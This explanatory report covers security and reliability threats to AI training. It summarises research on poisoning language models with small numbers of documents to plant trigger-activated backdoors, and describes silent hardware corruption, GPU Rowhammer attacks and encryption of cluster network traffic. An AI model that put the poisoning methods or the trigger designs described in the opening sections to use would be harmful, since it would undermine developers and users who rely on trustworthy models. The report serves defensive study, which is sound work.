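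They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models normally train on more text, so the main experiments used about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. These taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a certain phrase, after which the model would write gibberish. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the phrase.

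The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the pattern continues, larger datasets give no protection, and they may make the attack easier because they draw on more places where someone can plant text.

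The researchers found much the same in fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, while increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Whether an attacker could do much harm this way is less certain. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and one more useful to an attacker, such as inserting a flaw into code under certain conditions, might take more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models later go through. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Many current models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

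### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding clean data to poisoned data can sometimes make a backdoor work. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave 72% of its answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

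They saw the same pattern with two other kinds of data:

| Backdoor | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German to prompts that mention Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Misaligned answers under a particular system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier reads digits with a white patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Adding clean lists probably works because it lets training separate the effect of the task (continuing a list of numbers) from that of the trigger (the name). In the poisoned lists, the two always occur together, so training on those lists alone mostly links German to the task, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the hidden trait, which leaves the name as the best predictor of the trait.

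Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the hidden trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1), L rises to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

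It means little that 76% is close to the measured 72%, because the constants are only illustrative. But the formula matches the finding that unrelated clean data had no effect in the German experiment. It doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes works alone, as 50,000 lists did with another model.

These results don't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Their models were always trained on plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, which may have provided enough contrast.

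Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on two models with roughly 4 and 8 billion weights, and they made or selected the poisoned data themselves. The rise in misaligned answers was also fairly modest. Still, the finding implies that testing the full training mixture is safer than testing a supplier's data alone. A developer might train a small model on a new batch, see nothing wrong, and later create a backdoor by mixing the batch with similar data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that mark where examples came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing sources, though they haven't tested this.

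### Filtering, deduplication and control of sources

Developers filter training text with simple rules and classifiers, which are small models that score each document. These filters remove spam, garbled text and pages in the wrong language. They would probably catch many of the documents in the gibberish experiment, because those documents ended in random tokens. But the number lists contained nothing that a filter could detect by scoring each document separately.

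Poisoned documents are also rare, which makes an attack hard to detect. If every document were as long as those 250, 260 billion tokens would be about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag 155,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer can delete everything flagged, because that is only 0.1% of the data, but can't read it all to find out whether there was an attack.

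Deduplication removes repeated text, typically by comparing hashes to find exact copies and looking for documents that share many word sequences to find near-copies. Deduplication mainly saves computing time and keeps models from memorising passages, but it also limits the influence of someone who posts the same page on thousands of sites. It is less useful against an attack that needs only a few hundred documents.

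Developers can also restrict where data comes from. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that someone who buys an expired domain on such a list can change what later users receive. If the list's publisher includes a hash of each item, users can reject anything that has changed since, although they will also lose pages with harmless edits.

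Data from a reputable source can still be unsafe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

Controlling the sources of data is more effective for fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller and developers often know who wrote them. An attacker could be among the contractors who write the data, but people can read a useful sample of it. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If 250 of 155 million web documents are poisoned, the chance with the same size of sample is about 0.2%. In both cases, the reader would still have to recognise the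 poisoned example.

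## How do hardware faults corrupt training without warning?

Hashes and signatures protect finished files, but silent data corruption happens earlier, while a faulty chip is calculating the numbers.

An accelerator contains thousands of small circuits that multiply and add numbers. A manufacturing defect or wear can make one of them output a wrong bit. The chip normally does each calculation only once, so it has no second result to check against, and the next operation uses the wrong number as if it were right. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. The vendor's analysis suggested that long, heavy use had slowly changed the electrical resistance of the computing circuits.

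Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with each block of data and uses them to repair bits that change in storage. ECC can't detect mistakes in arithmetic, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Suppose a chip multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 14. The memory stores 14 with check bits that are correct for 14, so a later check finds nothing wrong.

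Other routine monitoring doesn't help much. Zheng and colleagues found that ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs. A hardware fault can also resemble a software bug. In one ByteDance job, a GPU made an error while computing where to send data, and the program crashed a few lines later, in correct code. Engineers sometimes spend weeks looking for a bug in such cases.

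### How often it happens

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's run had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Silent corruption therefore caused just over 1% of the roughly 466 failures over the 54 days.

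ByteDance has newer figures from running a detector called AEGIS on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Meta counted only interruptions, so its count of six may leave out most of the corruption that occurred.

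All the incidents AEGIS confirmed came from lasting defects in particular GPUs, not from passing events such as cosmic rays. Removing those GPUs helped reduce the number of incidents AEGIS detected from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

A cloud company gave Ma and colleagues rare access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on the same data on both. To rule out rounding differences, they used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines then produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

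Errors accumulate during training, which makes it hard to tell how large each one was. The researchers isolated them with two methods:

- In computation synchronisation, they compared the two machines after every attention and feed-forward module (the two main parts of each layer). They then replaced the faulty machine's output with the correct one, so that the next module started from correct numbers.
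- In parameter synchronisation, they let errors build up within one training step and compared the gradients at the end. They then copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty machine before the next step.

With computation synchronisation, three of the 15 machines made no errors. On the other 12, the average share of wrong numbers ranged from zero in some modules to about one in 35 in the worst case. The smallest share above zero was about one in 670 trillion. Errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work. On one machine, the wrong numbers at times differed from the right ones by an average of more than 100 times the correct value.

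With parameter synchronisation, all 15 machines produced some error in the gradients. The constant comparisons in the other test kept the accelerators less busy, which probably made faults rarer. The researchers measured the error relative to the true gradient:

error = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the healthy machine's gradient, g′ is the faulty machine's, and the bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The largest error in any step was 5.1%.

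Ma and colleagues then let the pairs train without any correction. The loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, looked the same on both machines in each pair, but their weights drifted apart. One faulty machine matched its partner exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though the machines had very different error rates. A fault therefore seems mainly to introduce a small difference in the weights, which further training amplifies.

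Faulty hardware can change a model's weights without making it less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion weights on six question-answering tasks. On most faulty machines, it became about as accurate as on a healthy one, and its answers changed no more than when the researchers reshuffled the training data. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for CosmosQA, a reading test. That model scored zero, compared with 91% for the model trained on the healthy machine.

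Each of these experiments ran on a single machine. In a large cluster, one faulty machine contributes only a small part of the gradient, which dilutes most errors. But training also lasts much longer, and the combined gradient changes every copy of the model. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, links the harm to how stable the training is. In its experiments, NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result) appeared when larger models were training, so model size may matter too.

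### What one wrong bit does to a number

The effect of a wrong bit depends heavily on its position. Models commonly train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent bits hold a code E, and the fraction bits hold a number f between 0 and 1. An ordinary positive number has the value

(1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

The number 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its exponent code is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Number the exponent bits from 0 on the right to 7 on the left. If bit j is 0, flipping it multiplies the number by 2^(2^j). If the bit is 1, flipping it divides the number by the same amount. Starting from 0.01, this gives:

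| Flipped bit | New exponent code | Effect | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bit 7 | 248 | Multiplies by 2¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent bit 3 | 112 | Divides by 256 | 0.000039 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 121 | Multiplies by 2 | 0.02 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 120 | Adds about 0.6% | 0.0101 |

A bit flip that shrinks one gradient among billions hardly matters, but one that multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ can make it outweigh all the others. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a model with 60 million weights. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the model's loss.

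### Errors that barely show in the loss

The effect of an error also depends on where in the model it occurs. In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to calculate a weight for each, then uses those weights to combine their values.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in different parts of two small models during training. Errors in the values and the feed-forward modules made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to some of its largest increases by the end of training. This is probably because attention converts its scores into shares that add up to one. Even a very wrong score produces shares of normal size, so nothing looks unusual, but the model learns from the wrong tokens.

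In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the location of an error mattered much less than the exponents of the numbers. TrainSDC therefore combines three protections:

1. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit fingerprints of the results.
2. It measures how much each attention and feed-forward module changes the size of the signal passing through the model, in a sample of layers. If one accelerator's figure is far from the median of the others, it raises an alarm.
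3. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 2¹⁵ times larger, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. The update stays the same, but the gradients have safer exponents while the accelerators are computing them.

An alarm from either of the two checks makes the program discard the step's gradients and repeat the step.

Scaling gives a gradient of 0.01 the exponent code 135, or 10000111. Flipping bit 7 would now shrink the gradient almost to zero. But scaling has also changed bit 6 from 1 to 0, and flipping that bit would multiply the gradient by 2⁶⁴. Scaling makes the worst case much less extreme but doesn't remove the danger. A larger factor would push some gradients beyond the range of the format.

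Xia and colleagues compared TrainSDC with other detectors on two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They injected faults at nearly every step, corrupting either 10 or 100,000 numbers each time. The table shows the results for 100,000 corrupted numbers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so a smaller increase is better.

| Method | Slowdown, Llama / Qwen | Perplexity increase, Llama / Qwen |
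|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | Training broke down |
| Alarm for jumps in the loss | About 0% | 27.6 / 36.3 |
| ATTNChecker, which verifies attention with checksums | 7.65% / 36.7% | 25.4 / 37.1 |
| LLMFT, a trained fault detector | 13.5% / 5.62% | 22.2 / 29.5 |
| Alarm for harmful weight updates | 12.1% / 11.2% | 1.25 / 1.14 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | 0.17 / 0.18 |

The alarm for harmful updates follows the work of Altenbernd and colleagues. It monitors the size of the weight updates and the gradient, and repeats the latest training step if either looks abnormal.

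TrainSDC did best on both models, but its designers ran the test and used the type of fault they had designed it for. The models had at most about a billion weights and trained on only 100 million tokens. In a separate test, the size monitor caught only 17 of 48 small faults on Llama and 7 of 48 on Qwen, so much of the protection came from TrainSDC's other two parts.

A more serious concern is that TrainSDC might miss real defects. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault passes quickly, and they turned fault injection off when the program repeated a step, but the GPUs that ByteDance caught stayed defective. If a circuit makes the same mistake twice, the fingerprints match and TrainSDC misses the error. Many defective GPUs fail only occasionally, though. One that Lei and colleagues tested went wrong once in 50 runs of a small training program. Repeating a calculation would usually expose a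 fault like that.

### Recomputing, watching, testing and restarting

Recomputation gives the clearest evidence, but doing everything twice would roughly double the cost of training. AEGIS mostly uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical. This method found 12 of ByteDance's 18 incidents.

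AEGIS found the other six with checksums or related warnings. A checksum tests a matrix multiplication by computing the row sums of the product in two ways. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93. A program can also add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by those two sums. This gives 41 and 93 again, with much less work. If the chip had put 51 in place of 50, the second row would add up to 94 instead of 93, which would reveal the error.

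Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines without much success. One problem is that bfloat16 rounds so coarsely that the two sums being compared often differ even without a fault. AEGIS adds up the product before the chip rounds it from 32 bits to 16, which let it detect errors about 10,000 times smaller than it could after rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect instead that the faults on Ma's machines were outside the matrix-multiplication circuits, where such checksums can't detect them.

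AEGIS ran the checksums on only a sample of operations, which kept the slowdown in ByteDance's production jobs to 0.86%. Other checks found only one more faulty GPU in the same period, but they could also have missed rare faults.

Statistical alarms need less computation than recomputing results, and they can cover parts of the model that nobody recomputes. But they miss errors that look like normal variation, and the gradient error that Ma measured was usually small. When Zheng and colleagues replayed jobs on GPUs with confirmed defects, watching the loss and gradient size revealed only 25% of them. These alarms also didn't identify which GPU was at fault.

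Fleet testing means running test programs on machines before deployment and whenever they are idle. Testing new machines isn't enough, because only a quarter of the defects in ByteDance's sample appeared before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year. Synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults occur only with a particular operation and range of numbers. Some GPUs failed in every replay of the job that had exposed them, while others failed in as few as one replay in 100 million. In a comparison by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's tests caught two of eight faulty machines and AEGIS caught all eight. All eight had passed stress tests before entering the cluster, so the sample was biased against such tests.

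ByteDance therefore also uses the job that went wrong as a test. Its SDCHunter system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes of their intermediate results. This only works if healthy GPUs produce identical results, so ByteDance fixes the order of calculations and messages during normal training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. After SDCHunter narrows the fault down to a group of machines, operators can remove the group and resume training within an hour, then look for the defective GPU offline. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs. The comparison needs at least one healthy copy as a reference.

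Restarting from a checkpoint repairs the model only if the checkpoint is older than the first error, and the training loss may not show when that error occurred. Operators also have to remove the defective GPU. When ByteDance ran the same job ten times from one checkpoint on the same cluster, the loss jumped in six runs, at different steps. Operators who keep several older checkpoints are more likely to find a clean one, but they lose more work by going back further. If a detector reacts immediately, they can repeat only the latest step, which takes much less computation.

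### Deliberate bit flips in GPU memory

Attackers can cause bit flips on purpose. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so often that neighbouring rows lose charge and bits in them flip, even if the program has no permission to change those rows.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits in an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with ECC turned off. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. Flipping one bit in a weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%. The weights were in FP16, which has five exponent bits. Flipping the top one can multiply a number by 65,536, which would turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

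The same team found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Later attacks could do more than damage models. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which could give an attacker control of the host machine. These attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can use.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then caused far more bit flips. The table shows results with ECC off, and its first four rows come from the earlier papers.

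| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

The higher numbers matter because they can defeat ECC, the main defence NVIDIA recommends. On these cards, ECC appears to add one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip in the same 16 bytes, ECC can treat them as a single error, flip a fourth bit and report a successful repair.

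With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one error an hour that the A6000 could detect but not repair. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. The researchers also gained full control of the host with ECC on, after about four days of preparation. One route used a triple bit flip that ECC had handled wrongly. Another used double bit flips, which worked because the card lets programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after it detects one. This second route worked only on hosts with the IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

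The researchers demonstrated these attacks on ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three cards didn't let them turn ECC on. GPUThor caused no flips on the tested cards that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with HBM, such as the H100, so the known attacks mainly threaten cheaper cards that run inference and smaller jobs. HBM may still be vulnerable, because some versions correct single flips inside the memory chip, which could hide the early signs of an attack. ECC can also miss accidental faults in HBM. AEGIS detected a single flipped bit in one GPU's HBM that should have been easy to repair but had raised no ECC error.

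On the A6000, ECC is off by default, takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It is still worth turning on for any GPU that runs strangers' programs, because it stops the four older attacks and makes GPUThor slower and easier to notice. ECC counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can reveal an attack in progress, although these counts were useless for finding ByteDance's defective circuits. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

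Operators can also keep customers' data apart. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, which prevents the kind of tampering that Lin and colleagues demonstrated with GPUHammer. Giving each customer a whole GPU has a similar effect but doesn't protect the host, because an ordinary program can carry out GPUThor's takeover on a card that nobody else is using.

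## How is traffic between servers and between data centres protected?

Isolating customers from each other in GPU memory is of limited use if one customer can read or disrupt another's network traffic. Most training clusters move that traffic with RDMA, whose standard versions, InfiniBand and RoCE, don't encrypt data.

### How a memory key grants access

Training clusters use RDMA because it is fast. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) connected two servers with 40 Gb/s network cards. RDMA moved data at 37.2 Gb/s with a delay of 0.74 microseconds, compared with 21.6 Gb/s and 8.95 microseconds for TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic. According to Meta, the slowest transfer between accelerators limits the speed of the whole training job.

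Suppose server B needs to write gradients into server A's memory.

1. A program on A registers a region of memory with A's network card. The card records the region's location and permissions in a table and returns a memory key, which is a 32-bit number.
2. A sends the region's address and key to B.
3. B sends a write request that contains the address, the key and the data.
4. A's card looks up the key in its table. If the address and permissions match, the card puts the data straight into memory.

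A's operating system helps set this up but takes no part in the write itself, so it can't apply its own access rules to B's requests, as Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoCE BALBOA*. The card checks the memory key and the packet's sequence number, but both travel unencrypted, and the card can't tell whether the sender obtained the key legitimately.

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), in *sRDMA*, warned that anyone who can intercept remote direct memory access (RDMA) traffic can read the data and alter it in transit. If the memory being accessed contains program code, altering a packet can make the server run the attacker's code. They designed a version of RDMA in which the network cards encrypt and authenticate messages with shared keys, and built it on programmable cards.

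A year later, the same research group showed in *ReDMArk* that RDMA's existing checks fail against attackers on the network and attackers who control one of the connected machines (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021). They could inject packets while posing as another machine, access memory without permission, and take a service down. Taranov (2021) reports ten vulnerabilities, six attacks the team carried out and eight proposed remedies.

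A developer that runs only its own jobs on a closed network may reasonably accept some of this risk, because an attacker first has to get into the cluster. A cloud company that rents machines on a shared network to strangers has much less reason to accept it.

### Exhausting a shared network card

Encryption wouldn't stop a customer from using up a network card's capacity while following RDMA's rules. Kim, Park and Kim (2025) tested this in *Noisy Neighbor* on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a card that several containers can share. Each container had its own virtual network card, but they all relied on the same physical card's small memories and processing circuits.

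When one container opened many connections and filled them with small requests, a neighbouring container's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 Gb/s. In other tests, the neighbour's delays grew by a factor of up to 1,117. The attacker's own traffic stayed below 5 Gb/s, so an operator who looked only for heavy users could easily have missed the attack.

In another test, three victims ran side by side, with six, three and one connections. Before the attack, their bandwidths were 15.9, 8.0 and 2.7 Gb/s, almost exactly in proportion to their connections. The card therefore seems to divide its capacity by connection rather than by customer, so customers who open more connections get more bandwidth. During the attack, all three victims lost more than 90% of their bandwidth within 40 seconds.

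Kim and colleagues used two servers and standard benchmark programs, so they didn't measure the effect on a real training job. They propose a defence that counts each container's operations and slows down the heaviest users, but they haven't built it. For now, an operator can avoid the problem by giving each customer a whole network card.

### Encrypting in the switch or in the network card

RDMA is fast partly because it takes work off the processor, so encrypting on the processor would undo much of the benefit. That leaves the network's switches and the servers' network cards as places to encrypt traffic.

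Bångsbo and colleagues implemented AES encryption on Intel's programmable Tofino switch, which has no encryption hardware, by replacing the cipher's arithmetic with lookup tables. Each 16-byte block needed ten passes through the switch.

| Data per packet | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 0.37 Gb/s |
| 32 bytes | 0.76 Gb/s |
| 64 bytes | 1.83 Gb/s |
| 128 bytes | 1.90 Gb/s |
| 256 bytes | 18% of packets lost even at 0.03 Gb/s |
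| 384 bytes | The switch program didn't compile |

The best result is about 5% of the speed the same servers reached without encryption. Packets of 4,096 bytes, a common size for RDMA, would need 2,560 passes each. Bångsbo and colleagues call the system viable for production use, but that can't apply to a training cluster.

The protection is also weak. The switch encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see patterns. The system doesn't detect altered or repeated packets, and the cable between the server and the switch is unprotected. Intel has been phasing out Tofino since 2025.

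Network cards are a better place for encryption. Heer and colleagues added AES to an experimental 100 Gb/s RDMA card, although their example also encrypts each block separately. Google had already deployed a card in its production data centres that encrypts remote memory traffic at the full 100 Gb/s, which Singhvi, Akella and colleagues (2020) describe in *1RMA*. The paper attributes RDMA's poor fit for shared data centres to its reliance on connections and to complex policies built into the hardware, so Google designed its card to work without connections.

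### Four protocols compared

MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's Transport Security Subsystem (TSS) all use strong ciphers. They differ mainly in how far the encryption reaches.

| Protocol | What it encrypts | Who holds the keys | What switches on the way can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Everything after the Ethernet addresses, on one link | The two devices at the ends of the link | The whole packet, because each switch decrypts it |
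| IPsec | The contents of IP packets, between two machines or two sites | The machines or gateways at the two ends | Outer addresses and packet sizes |
| PSP | Each connection's packets, from a point the operator chooses | The two ends of the connection | Outer addresses and any headers left unencrypted |
| TSS | Ultra Ethernet's transport headers and data | Every member of a group, and the service that manages it | Addresses, congestion marks and any headers left unencrypted |

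**MACsec** is the simplest to operate because it works below everything else on the link, including RDMA. According to Nokia's documentation, an administrator gives both devices the same long-term key. One device then creates a random traffic key, encrypts it under a key derived from the long-term one, and sends it to the other device. The device that created the traffic key replaces it periodically.

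MACsec encrypts traffic separately on each link. A packet between two racks may cross three switches, and each one decrypts it and encrypts it again, so an intruder who controls one switch can read all the traffic that passes through it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* therefore recommends MACsec for single links and other protocols for end-to-end protection. The article promotes Rambus, a security company that sells products for all of these protocols, but MACsec does have this limitation.

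**IPsec** keeps the packet encrypted across all the switches between its two ends. It can carry RoCE, because RoCE packets are ordinary IP packets, but it is hard to scale. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022), in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, give two reasons why Google rejected it inside its data centres. Google needed a separate key for each connection, which IPsec didn't offer, and IPsec hardware stores the state of each encrypted channel in a table on the card. At 256 bytes for each direction, ten million connections would need about 5 gigabytes, far more than an affordable card could hold.

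**PSP**, Google's own protocol, doesn't need a table of connection keys on the receiving side. When a packet arrives, the network card recalculates the connection's key from a number in the packet's header and a single secret device key stored on the card. The memory needed to receive traffic therefore doesn't grow with the number of connections. Encryption in software had taken about 0.7% of Google's total processing power, and by 2022 PSP was saving 0.5% of the total.

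PSP also lets operators leave part of the transport header readable but protected against changes. Google uses this to work out which application is responsible for which traffic, but it lets eavesdroppers learn the same thing.

The device key never leaves the network card, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*. Operators usually replace the key daily, and the card keeps the previous one so that existing connections continue to work. A connection that hasn't obtained a new key by the next replacement stops working. Linux supports PSP only for TCP, so a cluster can't use Linux's PSP support to protect RDMA. PSP has no standard method for the two ends of a connection to agree on keys. Programs can agree on them over TLS, the protocol that protects websites, and then switch to PSP.

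Others have borrowed PSP's idea of derived keys. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), an IETF draft from July, would bring a similar method to IPsec, with large computing clusters as one of its uses.

### How Ultra Ethernet's secure domains work

Ultra Ethernet is a standard for AI networks from a consortium whose founders include AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft. It replaces RoCE's way of transporting data but runs on ordinary Ethernet switches. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, who wrote the specification, explain its security layer in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025).

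The basic unit is the secure domain, a group of network endpoints (roughly, network cards) that are allowed to communicate with each other. A domain can cover one training job or several. A management service gives every member the same 256-bit domain key and changes the key when members join or leave.

Members can encrypt packets with the domain key directly. Alternatively, each sender can use its own key, which its card calculates from the domain key and an address. Someone who discovers a sender's key can't use it to calculate the domain key. The receiver makes the same calculation as the sender, so it doesn't have to store a key for every sender. Another variant is for servers with many clients.

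The default cipher is AES-GCM. It encrypts the data and adds a 16-byte tag, which the receiver uses to check that nobody has changed the packet. The tag also covers the IP addresses, so an attacker can't pass off a packet as coming from another machine. The tag and the security header together add 28 or 32 bytes to each packet, which is less than 1% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

AES-GCM requires every packet to have a number, called a nonce, that has not been used before with the same key. If two packets share a key and a nonce, an eavesdropper can compare them to learn about their contents and may be able to forge new packets. The risk is greater when a group shares a key, because two members might pick the same nonce without knowing it.

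Each Ultra Ethernet packet therefore carries a 64-bit stamp. Sixteen bits identify the epoch, a period that the management service defines, and 48 bits count the sender's packets. The security header can also identify the sender, which presumably keeps two members with the same count from producing the same nonce. Before encryption, the network card combines the nonce with a secret mask so that an attacker can't predict the value that goes into the cipher.

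PSP cards can take their nonces from a precise clock instead of a packet counter. According to slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, adjusting the clock could cause a nonce to repeat. The counter doesn't have this problem, but it must never restart under the same key.

#### Packets that an attacker sends again

An attacker who can't read or change a packet might still record it and send it again. If the packet adds a gradient to a running total, the receiver would count that gradient twice. Within a connection, the receiver can easily prevent this by ignoring packets whose sequence numbers it has already received. Ultra Ethernet requires endpoints to close and reopen a connection after two billion packets, before the sequence numbers can repeat.

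Replay attacks are harder to prevent on a new connection, because Ultra Ethernet starts sending data immediately, without the usual handshake. An attacker could resend the opening packets of an old connection so that the receiver accepts them as the start of a new one. The specification combines two defences against this.

- The sender asks for a starting number, and the receiver picks one at random. Old packets won't match it. This delays the start by one round trip.
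- The receiver remembers the lowest number it will accept. If a connection ends at packet 5,000, the next one has to start at 5,001 or higher, and the receiver tells the sender so as the connection closes. The sender can then start without delay, while replayed packets from the old connection have numbers that are too low.

#### What the switches may still change

Switches have to signal congestion, but TSS gives them no keys, so it leaves congestion marks unprotected. It also doesn't protect trimming, in which an overloaded switch cuts off a packet's data and forwards only the headers so that the receiver knows to request the data again. A hostile switch could presumably slow down a job by marking or trimming packets needlessly, although it couldn't read or alter the data. To limit the damage, the specification forbids receivers from opening a connection in response to a trimmed packet.

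### How long can one key last?

Every packet encrypted under a key slightly improves an attacker's chances against AES-GCM, so a key has a limited life. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on whether the security analysis considers a single user or many. Modern network cards reach these limits quickly. At 800 Gb/s with 4,096-byte packets, and ignoring headers, one sender transmits

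800 × 10⁹ / (8 × 4,096) ≈ 24.4 million packets per second.

It reaches the lower limit of 2²⁷ (about 134 million) packets in 5.5 seconds and the upper limit of about 24 billion in just under 17 minutes.

If a whole domain encrypts with the domain key directly, all its packets count towards the same limit, and the time to reach that limit shrinks in proportion to the number of senders.

| Senders sharing one key | Time to 2²⁷ packets | Time to 2³⁴·⁵ packets |
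|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 seconds | 16.6 minutes |
| 100 | 55 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.55 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |

These times assume that every machine sends at full speed constantly. Accelerators also spend time computing, so the real times would be longer. Even so, no management service could comfortably distribute a new key to 10,000 machines several times a second. Using the domain key directly therefore suits small groups or slow traffic.

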